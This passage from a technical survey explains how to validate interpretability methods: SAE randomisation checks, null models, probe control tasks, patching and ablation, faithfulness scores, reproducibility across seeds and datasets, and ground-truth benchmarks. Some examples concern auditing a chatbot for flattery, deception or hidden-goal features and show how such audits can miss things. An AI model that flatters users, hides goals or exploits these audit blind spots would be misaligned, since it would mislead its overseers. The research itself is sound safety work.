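In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in activation space. In one version, the researchers fixed the directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they also trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. This version nearly matched ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on the single-feature concept test (0.69 against 0.72). On RAVEL, the benchmark that swaps facts such as a city's country, it scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

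The alarming near-ties come from the more lenient version, which lets a direction turn by up to about 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.8) and so leaves room for a good deal of learning. With completely fixed directions, the RAVEL score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs, so that benchmark does detect learning. Random directions still score surprisingly well, because among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict on SAEs, and they suggest that any new SAE design should beat these random versions by a clear margin.

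They also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the common ones, and the best recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

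### Dead salmon and null models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a then-standard analysis. In the results, some regions of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested a very large number of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance. An interpretability researcher who tests 10,000 neurons for a link to a concept at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 500 false discoveries even if no neuron is related to it.

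*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the field has the same disease in a more stubborn form. Correcting for multiple tests would have saved the salmon study. It would not save a probe that reads sentiment far better than chance from a random network, because that effect is real. What the researcher needs is a null model, a version of the network that lacks the mechanism in question but keeps everything else that might produce a good score. She then asks how often the null model does as well as the real one:

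p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the trained model) / (number of null models + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tried this on BERT, an early language model, by training linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, and a probe can learn from those vectors that "terrible" suggests a negative review. On a second task, labelling words by part of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

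The other layers may still contain information about nouns and verbs, since much of it is already in the vectors that enter the network. The test shows that those layers add little a probe can detect. A researcher can find out what a single block of layers contributes by randomising only that block. To find out when a model acquired an ability, partly trained versions make a better null. Several of these tests need at most one extra run of the model, so computing time is a poor reason to skip them. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to find ideas worth testing.

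### Giving a probe a meaningless task

Testing a probe on a randomised network can show whether its result depends on the network's training, but not whether the probe learned the task itself. A powerful enough probe can learn almost any task from activations that merely identify the input.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from a language model called ELMo. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. There is no pattern to discover, and the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They then computed

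selectivity = accuracy on the real concept − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe does well on the concept and badly on the nonsense.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have about the same accuracy, but the large network learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity by 12 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

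Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to hold the information. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut. When they used a small neural network as the probe, it reached 97.1% accuracy on an untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the second layer, which suggests that the two probes reached similar accuracy in different ways. The randomised-model check alone would have implied that the second layer had learned nothing about grammar, so it is worth running both checks.

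The control has to match the shortcut the evaluator is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained a control probe on those. Random labels assigned word by word would not have revealed this shortcut. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC measures ranking accuracy, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

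One reasonable objection to control tasks is that low selectivity may partly reflect the model rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It scored 74.48% on a random-label task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether the probe alone is responsible for success on random labels, since activations that identify each word clearly make the labels easier to memorise. Barez and colleagues say more cautiously that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe relied on spurious features.

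Even a highly selective probe supports only the first of the four claims.

### Patching and ablation

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers change that information inside the model and see how its behaviour changes. The usual method is activation patching. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". Researchers can measure the behaviour as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The numbers below are invented.

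1. Run the model on this sentence and save its activations. The score difference is 3.0.
2. Run it on a matching sentence in which Mary gives the drink. Now "John" is correct, and the difference is −3.0.
3. Run the second sentence again. When the computation reaches the component under study, replace its activation with the one saved from the first sentence, and let the model carry on.
4. See how far the difference has moved from −3.0 towards 3.0. If it reaches 0, the patch has recovered (0 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0), or half, of the effect.

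The two sentences should match in everything except the fact of interest. If the second sentence were about the weather, the patch would carry over many differences at once, and a large effect would be hard to interpret.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying an activation from the second sentence into the first to see whether the behaviour breaks. The two directions test different things. Suppose two components each carry the name "Mary" and either is enough to produce the answer. Copying one into the second sentence may restore the answer, but damaging one in the first sentence may do nothing because the other takes over. A researcher who only damaged the component would wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

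Ablation is simpler and removes a component's information without putting anything specific in its place. There are three common ways to do it. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average activation over many inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input, which makes it a form of patching.

None of these methods removes information without side effects. If a component never outputs zero in normal use, setting it to zero can break the model simply because the value is unusual. The network may also compensate for the damage. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on this "hydra effect", as well as cases in which researchers patched only part of an activation and produced the expected change by activating a different pathway. It helps to apply the same patch to a few randomly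 chosen components of similar size and to check that unrelated behaviours survive. If damage anywhere has the same effect, the researcher has learned little except that the model is fragile.

### The faithfulness score

Patching a single component tests whether the model uses it. For the third claim, that a circuit explains most of a behaviour, researchers keep the circuit, ablate everything else and measure what is left. Because the raw result depends on the units of measurement, they rescale it:

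faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated)

Here "full model" is the intact model's score on the behaviour, "fully ablated" is its score when researchers ablate every component, and "circuit" is its score when they ablate everything except the circuit. If the full model scores 3.0 on the Mary and John task, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 2.6, then

faithfulness = (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.4 / 2.8 ≈ 0.86

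The circuit recovers about 86% of what the whole network adds over the fully ablated model. Subtracting the ablated model's score hardly matters here, but it would if that model still did well. If it had scored 2.0, the same circuit would recover only 60%.

Some public benchmarks rank circuit-finding methods by scores of this kind, which depend heavily on the choice of ablation. Suppose the 0.2 came from mean ablation. If the researchers instead replace each activation with the one from the sentence in which Mary gives the drink, the fully ablated model is equivalent to the original model run on that sentence, and its score is −3.0. A circuit that still scored 2.6 would now have a faithfulness of 5.6 / 6.0, or about 0.93. A circuit that scored 0, and so favored neither name, would count as 50% faithful, compared with just below zero under mean ablation.

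The circuit's own score usually depends on the ablation method too, because its components receive inputs from the ablated parts of the model. If researchers replace those parts' activations with averages over many sentences of the same form, the averages still carry whatever the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit then only has to determine which name. Zero ablation also removes this shared information, so a circuit that looked nearly complete may fail because it relied on components outside it. Since the ablation method changes the circuit's task, a faithfulness score is close to meaningless without a description of the ablation, and one shouldn't compare scores from papers that used different methods.

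Averages can also hide failures. A circuit that scores 5.2 on half the sentences and 0 on the other half fails completely on half the cases, but it has the same average as one that scores 2.6 every time. The whole network always scores exactly 1, but a circuit can score higher if the researchers left out components that work against the behaviour. A large circuit can also score well merely because it leaves little out, so a fair comparison is with random circuits of the same size.

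### When more than one explanation passes

A circuit that passes all these checks may not be the only one that explains the behaviour. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers who searched small networks exhaustively found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even when they counted only circuits that were both faithful and as small as possible. The paper attributes this to overdetermination, meaning that the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour on their own.

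It expresses the problem in terms of questions. Suppose an explanation e has to answer questions q about the network, such as what the model would output if somebody set a given activation to a given value. The error of the explanation is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the explanation's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error, the evidence picks it out. If several tie, the honest result is the whole set, and a method that prints one of them has in effect chosen arbitrarily. Collecting more data of the same kind will not break the tie, because the tied explanations agree on every question of that kind.

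A different kind of test can distinguish between rival explanations that fit the same results. Ablation mostly tests what happens when part of the network is missing. Swapping in activations from other inputs, as in the test on a city's country, tests what happens when that part holds a specific different value, and rival explanations more often make different predictions about this. The share of swaps whose outcome an explanation predicts correctly is its interchange-intervention accuracy. Even a high accuracy doesn't rule out a rival that scores equally well. If researchers allow a very flexible rule for matching the explanation to the activations, they can also get a high accuracy on a network that doesn't work the way the explanation describes at all.

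In the translation example, "the neuron stands for doctor" and "the neuron stands for male" make the same predictions for every sentence in the imaginary training data. To test the fourth claim, the researcher should look for sentences where their predictions differ and write down both predictions before running the model. She should also compare the explanation with a simple baseline. If the model writes the masculine form in 90% of all sentences about doctors, always guessing "el" is right 90% of the time, so an explanation has to do better than that to show predictive value.

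## Checking that a finding is robust

A finding is robust if it survives changes that should not matter. A finding can pass every check on one run of a method and still depend on accidents of that run. Suppose an auditor trains an SAE on a chatbot's activations and reports a feature that is active when the chatbot flatters its user. She would expect the same result if she retrained the SAE from a different random starting point, used other conversations or changed a minor setting.

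A finding that fails a robustness check may be false, but the activations may also allow several equally good descriptions, or the auditor may have used too few examples to get a stable answer. She should drop the claim if it is false, weaken it if other descriptions fit equally well, and collect more data if the sample was too small.

### Training the same SAE twice

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of a small Pythia model. They changed only the seed, training both SAEs on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order.

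Each SAE had 32,768 features in no particular order, so the researchers first paired them up using an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder's vectors and once for the decoder's, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features passed, and for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

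Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others, and many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The feature paired with it in another SAE responded to odd characters inside longer words. So if an SAE has no deception feature, that is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, because another seed might have produced one.

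Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, want researchers to report consistency routinely. They pair the features of two SAEs in a similar way and compute

consistency = average over all pairs of |cosine similarity of the two decoder directions|

A score of 1 means the two runs found the same directions. On a small Pythia model, TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each input, scored about 0.80 over three runs. The average similarity was 0.96 for the most common features and 0.51 for the rarest, so a feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour may be among the least likely to reappear in another run.

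The two papers disagree about TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found them less stable than an older design, while Song and colleagues found them among the most consistent. The scores are hard to compare, since an average similarity of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of features are shared. Song and colleagues also studied a different part of the model, chose the settings that gave each design its best consistency, and used SAEs half the size. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs overlap more. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and also found that differences in design, objectives and settings complicate conclusions about how well SAEs work.

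Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect consistency. Suppose every activation is exactly x = Af, where A holds d feature directions and f is a list with at most k non-zero entries, and no two different lists of this kind give the same activation. Then there is a set of k × C(d, k)² data points for which all perfect solutions are the same apart from the order and scale of their features. Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d, so 16 features with 3 active require 940,800 points. In a toy experiment of this size, a TopK SAE scored 0.97 against the true features with only 50,000 points, so the theorem uses more data than is strictly necessary. But real SAEs have thousands of features and never reconstruct activations perfectly, so the theorem shows that consistency is possible but doesn't guarantee it.

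Their artificial data also show how two runs can differ without either being wrong. When an SAE had 160 features and the data were built from 80, its features matched the true ones well (0.95), but features from separate runs matched each other less well (0.77). Each run had found the true features but used its spare capacity differently. With 80 features for data built from 800, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60 because no run could represent all 800.

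Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern in language models. Stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but groups of them reflected a structure that reappeared across seeds. Seed dependence therefore often means that several descriptions of the same structure are valid. It does refute the stronger claim that one SAE's list contains the features the model really uses.

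### The neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

A finding can depend on the text used to obtain it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

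The researchers then tested 25 neurons on four collections of text totaling 624,712 sentences. Annotators looked at ten sentences at a time without knowing whether these were a neuron's top ten or a random set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but only 14% of the random ones, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in activation space also looked just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of cases.

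Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns.

This instability shows that neuron 221 is not a general detector of questions about songs, although its top sentences on Quora are questions about songs. The researchers needed other kinds of text to discover this. They already had 164,246 questions from Quora, and more would not have helped. They did find some more general directions. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and common words they examined, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose, which is far more than chance would produce.

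*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tried to avoid the illusion by studying neurons that predict a particular next word and by using a varied collection of text. The top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of that collection. This check is useful but weak, because two parts can still be very similar. The problem also affects SAEs. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Probes can also fail on new data.

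### Circuits that change with the sample and the settings

Researchers usually choose a circuit by averaging each connection's effect over many inputs and keeping the connections that score highest. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the result depends on chance at each stage. They used three standard language tasks, including the one about Mary and John, with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

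In GPT-2 small, a connection's exact effect varied across inputs with a standard deviation of about half the average effect. Computing exact effects is slow, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients, and the estimates' standard deviation was often larger than their average.

Averaging reduces this noise slowly. If the standard deviation of a connection's score across inputs equals its average, the mean over 100 inputs has a standard error of about 1/√100, or 10%, of that average. If the cutoff is 5% below the connection's true score, the connection will wrongly drop out of the circuit in about 31% of samples of 100 inputs and about 16% of samples of 400. A circuit with many borderline connections will therefore vary from sample to sample.

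To measure this, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, so that some examples appeared twice and others not at all, and repeated the whole analysis on each. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have a Jaccard index of 14/26, or 0.54. Under bootstrap resampling, the average index over all models and tasks was 0.561. The index was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for reworded prompts. It is odd that resampling the same data changed the circuits more than using new data did. One possible reason is that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples in the original. The circuits were also less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

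Settings mattered even more. In one Llama model, the researchers changed how they averaged the scores and what they substituted for a connection's normal activation. On a task about comparing years, this turned a circuit of 28 connections into one of 10. The two circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086, yet they performed about equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs.

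Like the choice of ablation, the strength of a disturbance affects what an experiment tests as well as its result. When researchers corrupt an input with random noise, the amount of noise determines whether they are testing which components respond to slight disturbances or to severe ones. If they find different circuits at different noise levels, both may therefore be correct.

Méloux and colleagues do not claim that unstable circuits are false. Circuits may vary because the sample was too small or because there are several good circuits. A researcher can partly separate these explanations by repeating the analysis with more data. If the circuits converge, the sample was too small, but if they keep falling into a few distinct groups, there are probably several good circuits. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits sometimes clustered around more than one value, though a few borderline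 connections could also explain this. The Jaccard index also counts every connection equally, so circuits with a low score may still share a stable core.

### Eighty-five perfect circuits

A single behaviour can have many incompatible circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

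The researchers ran every possible circuit in this network on its own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, and on average they could assign logical operations to each circuit's neurons in about 536 consistent ways. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for parts that behaved like each algorithm's steps when altered. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

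The problem got worse as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less capacity unused. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

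These counts exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants to know which algorithm a network uses, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. The networks are also far simpler than language models, but even here the standard tests could not distinguish between two different algorithms. A circuit that works on its own may not be what the intact network relies on, so some of the 85 could be wrong as accounts of the network. A researcher who finds one perfect circuit should therefore claim only that it is sufficient for the behaviour, not that it is the mechanism.

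### When two methods explain the same prediction differently

People often notice instability when two attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often ran into such disagreements. One interviewee described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

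The researchers compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures was the share of the top k features that two methods have in common:

agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

A stricter version of the score requires a feature to have the same rank in both lists. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, the researchers compared the 11 most important words, and most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the strict version. Agreement looked better for a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would be labelled high-risk, but that dataset had only seven features, and they compared the top five. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three features, so the score that ignores rank could not fall below 0.6.

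Some methods disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model's score is 3a + b, and for one applicant a is 0.1 and b is 2. The gradient ranks a first, because a small change in a has three times the effect of the same change in b. Gradient × input ranks b first, because b contributes 2 to the score and a contributes only 0.3. Both rankings are correct. When Krishna and colleagues compared methods on data about defendants, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

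Disagreement between methods may mean only that several descriptions are valid. But if two methods claim to measure the same quantity and give opposite answers, at least one is wrong about that prediction. Users rarely work out which case they are in. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations, participants in 86% of responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

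*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This could make a model easier to work with, but it weakens agreement as evidence, because the training rewards agreement whether or not the explanations are correct.

### Trying another model

Whether a finding should hold for other base models depends on the claim. If an auditor finds a feature for flattery in one chatbot, its absence from another is evidence against the claim that language models in general represent flattery this way, but not against the claim that the first chatbot does. With a model organism, the result may also depend on how researchers trained the model to show the behaviour.

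Results can differ between two models for reasons other than the models themselves. The overlap Paulo and Belrose measured fell from 42% on Pythia to 30% on Llama, but the Llama SAE also had four times as many features, which by itself tends to reduce overlap. A fair comparison would, as far as possible, change only the model.

### Does a useful tool need a unique answer?

Many researchers would reply that uniqueness is the wrong standard. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a way to divide up the activations that is useful in practice, and do not expect them to be a complete list of the features the model really uses. Méloux and colleagues point out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict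 or control a model.

Song and colleagues answer that a useful description is more useful if it is stable. Researchers who spend weeks labelling features can reuse the labels only if the features reappear, and anyone who relies on a feature to verify that a model is safe needs to know that the feature was not an accident of one run.

The pragmatic reply works for some uses and not for others. A developer who uses a feature to make a chatbot less flattering can measure directly whether it flatters less, so it doesn't matter much if another seed would have given her a different feature with the same effect. But an engineer who disables one circuit to remove a dangerous ability needs to know whether a second circuit can take over. And an auditor who says that a model has no hidden goal, because she found no feature for one, is assuming that her list of features is complete.

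For decisions like whether to release a model, it makes sense to test the conclusion as well as the features. An auditor's conclusion is robust if five SAEs give her different lists of features but each list leads her to the same hidden behaviour.

### A minimum protocol

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only after at least 100 bootstrap samples and with an average Jaccard index above 0.8. None of the overall averages in their experiments reached that level. Most other methods have no agreed standard, but an evaluator could reasonably start by deciding, before running anything, what will count as getting the same result again.

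| What to change | Minimum number of repeats | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 5 full runs | The score of every run, the range from lowest to highest, and the share of features that reappear |
| Sample of inputs | 100 bootstrap samples, repeating the whole analysis each time | The average, the interval that contains the middle 90% of scores, and the average overlap |
| Source of the data | 3 different sources, including the kind of data on which people will use the method | A separate result for each source, without averaging them |
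| Settings | 2 reasonable alternatives for each important choice, and some combinations | The worst result as well as the usual one |
| Method | 1 other method that measures the same quantity | How often the two agree, compared with chance |
| Base model | 1 other model, if the claim is general | The result for each model |

Five seeds are too few for a percentile interval, but their range is informative. If the runs are independent, the chance that the range contains the median of all possible runs is 1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 94%. With three runs it is only 75%. For the bootstrap, a 90% interval is safer than the usual 95% when there are only 100 samples, because the ends of a 95% interval would depend on the two or three most extreme results. If each run takes little compute, 1,000 samples are better.

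A hundred circuits give 4,950 pairwise overlap scores, but these scores are not independent, and treating them as if they were would make the confidence interval much too narrow. The evaluator should also repeat any step that involves human judgement. If one person names the features, a second person should name them without seeing the first person's labels, with some random sets of examples mixed in.

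## Testing on concepts with known answers

A method can make the same mistake with every seed and dataset, so consistent answers are not necessarily correct. To find out how often a method is right, researchers test it on cases where they already know the answer.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) points out that researchers testing an interpretability method need to know the answer about the model, which may differ from the answer about the world. If a network has learned to recognise a red-beaked species of bird by the branch it sits on, an explanation that highlights the beak is wrong about the network, even though the species does have a red beak.

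Researchers can be most certain how a network works when they build it to work that way, but such a network may not resemble one that learned from data. Benchmarks differ mainly in how much realism their designers gave up for this certainty.

### Networks compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Because the weights come from the program instead of training, the program is an exact account of what the network does.

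One of their programs reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program first marks each letter 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if not, then averages the marks up to each position. The compiler turns the marking into a layer that handles each position separately, and the averaging into an attention layer, which moves information between positions. It also gives each variable its own dimensions in the activations. The finished network has 14 dimensions. A researcher can compare the output of a circuit-finding method with the program line by line.

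A probe can mislead even in this tiny network. It could detect whether a letter is "x" before the network has computed the mark, because the input already has a dimension for "x". In an ordinary network, a researcher might wrongly conclude from a similar result that an early layer had computed what the probe detected.

Compiled networks are tidier than real ones. Anyone can read their variables directly from the activations, whereas real networks seem to pack many features into shared dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The compiler also can't express computations that only make some next words more likely, as many circuits in language models do.

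Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network still worked with six dimensions. A compressed network for sorting numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. After training, the known answer no longer described the sorting network exactly, apparently because the network had switched to a different way of storing each number's target position.

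### Networks trained to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained networks to follow a circuit chosen in advance. Their benchmark has 86 small transformers, 85 of which implement compiled programs. The other implements a simplified version of the circuit for the Mary and John task. The training rewards three things:

1. The network gives the right outputs.
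2. When the researchers swap in an activation from another input at a component that belongs to the circuit, the output changes just as it would in the original program.
3. When they make the same kind of swap at a component outside the circuit, the output doesn't change.

The researchers added the third requirement themselves. In networks trained without it, components outside the circuit did some of the computation, so the supposed ground truth was false. With it, the researchers could train every network until both kinds of swap gave the right result 100% of the time on validation data. The weights of these networks also resemble an ordinary trained network's much more closely than a compiled network's weights do, because most of a compiled network's weights are zero.

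Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks and scored how well each ranked the true connections above the others. ACDC, which tests connections by swapping activations, beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. A gradient-based shortcut called edge attribution patching did badly, but a version that averages several gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC. They conclude that this version is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a non-significant difference on 16 networks is not enough to establish that.

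When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the answer key's circuits affected the output. They say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, though it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

### Controlling the data instead of the network

Researchers can also train a network normally but control its training data. For *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has 1,000 images of each combination and excludes scenes that already contained one of the objects.

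They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network could only guess, while the scene network did as well as before. This doesn't reveal exactly how much a dog matters to either network, but it shows that the dog matters far more to the object network. A good method should therefore have a large contrast score:

contrast = importance of the object to the object network − importance of the object to the scene network

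For finer comparisons, they pasted dogs into every picture of one scene, then of two scenes, and so on up to all ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene had one, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%, because a dog no longer helped to identify the scene. The scores from GradCAM and from TCAV, a method that measures the importance of whole concepts, closely tracked this decline in the dog's importance. Guided backpropagation outlined the dog almost equally clearly every time, consistent with its failure in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. Kim helped to develop TCAV, so an independent replication would be useful.

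In another test, the researchers added a dog to a picture and adjusted the dog's pixels until adding it barely changed the network's output, though it still looked like a dog. Most methods rated this irrelevant dog much more important than the part of the scene it covered, and did so in over 80% of the examples. GradCAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions, but the plain gradient had done poorly on contrast. The best method therefore depends on which mistake an evaluator most wants to avoid.

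### Facts about cities, and suites of tasks

RAVEL, the source of the example of moving Paris to Japan, tests methods on ordinary language models, using facts about cities and people that anyone can look up. A method fails if it copies too much, for example by giving Paris Tokyo's latitude when it should change only the country.

An atlas gives the correct country for a city, but the model may have learned a different one, so researchers still have to check. If a model has learned that Sydney is in New Zealand, a faithful method will find "New Zealand", and scoring against the atlas will count that as an error. Researchers can avoid this by keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly, but then they test the method only on facts that the model has learned well.

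*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) combines four tasks and five models into a benchmark with two contests, one for finding circuits and one for finding variables, such as the country in the Paris example. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a public competition that used the benchmark, explains the scoring. In the circuit contest, each method produces circuits of different sizes, and its score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so a method scores higher if its small circuits already contain the important parts. Suppose two methods both reach a faithfulness of 0.9 with half of the network and 1 with all of it. If one reaches 0.6 with a tenth of the network and the other only 0.3, their areas are about 0.81 and 0.73.

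In the variable contest, an entrant names a location in the model and supplies a rule for rewriting the activations there as separate features. The organisers then change the feature that is supposed to hold the concept and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over the network's parts did best on circuits. The best method on variables was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn which directions in activation space carry a named concept. SAE features did no better than the model's own neurons.

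That last result counts against using SAEs to locate concepts we can already name. It counts less against using them for open-ended search, because DAS has the advantage of being trained on the target concept and can't find concepts nobody has thought of.

In the 2025 competition, entrants improved on the earlier circuit results by combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects were unstable. On variables, they made substantial gains by rewriting the activations with non-linear functions or small neural networks. These gains need checking on a randomised network, because very flexible functions can score well for the wrong reasons.

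*SAEBench* is a benchmark suite only for SAEs. Its main finding was that gains on the usual proxy measures, such as how well an SAE reconstructs activations, do not reliably lead to better practical performance. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data, in which SAEs with good reconstruction still missed most of the true features. Other suites, such as AxBench and Pando, focus more on whether interpretability methods beat simpler ones.

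### Stripes on zebras and signs of eye disease

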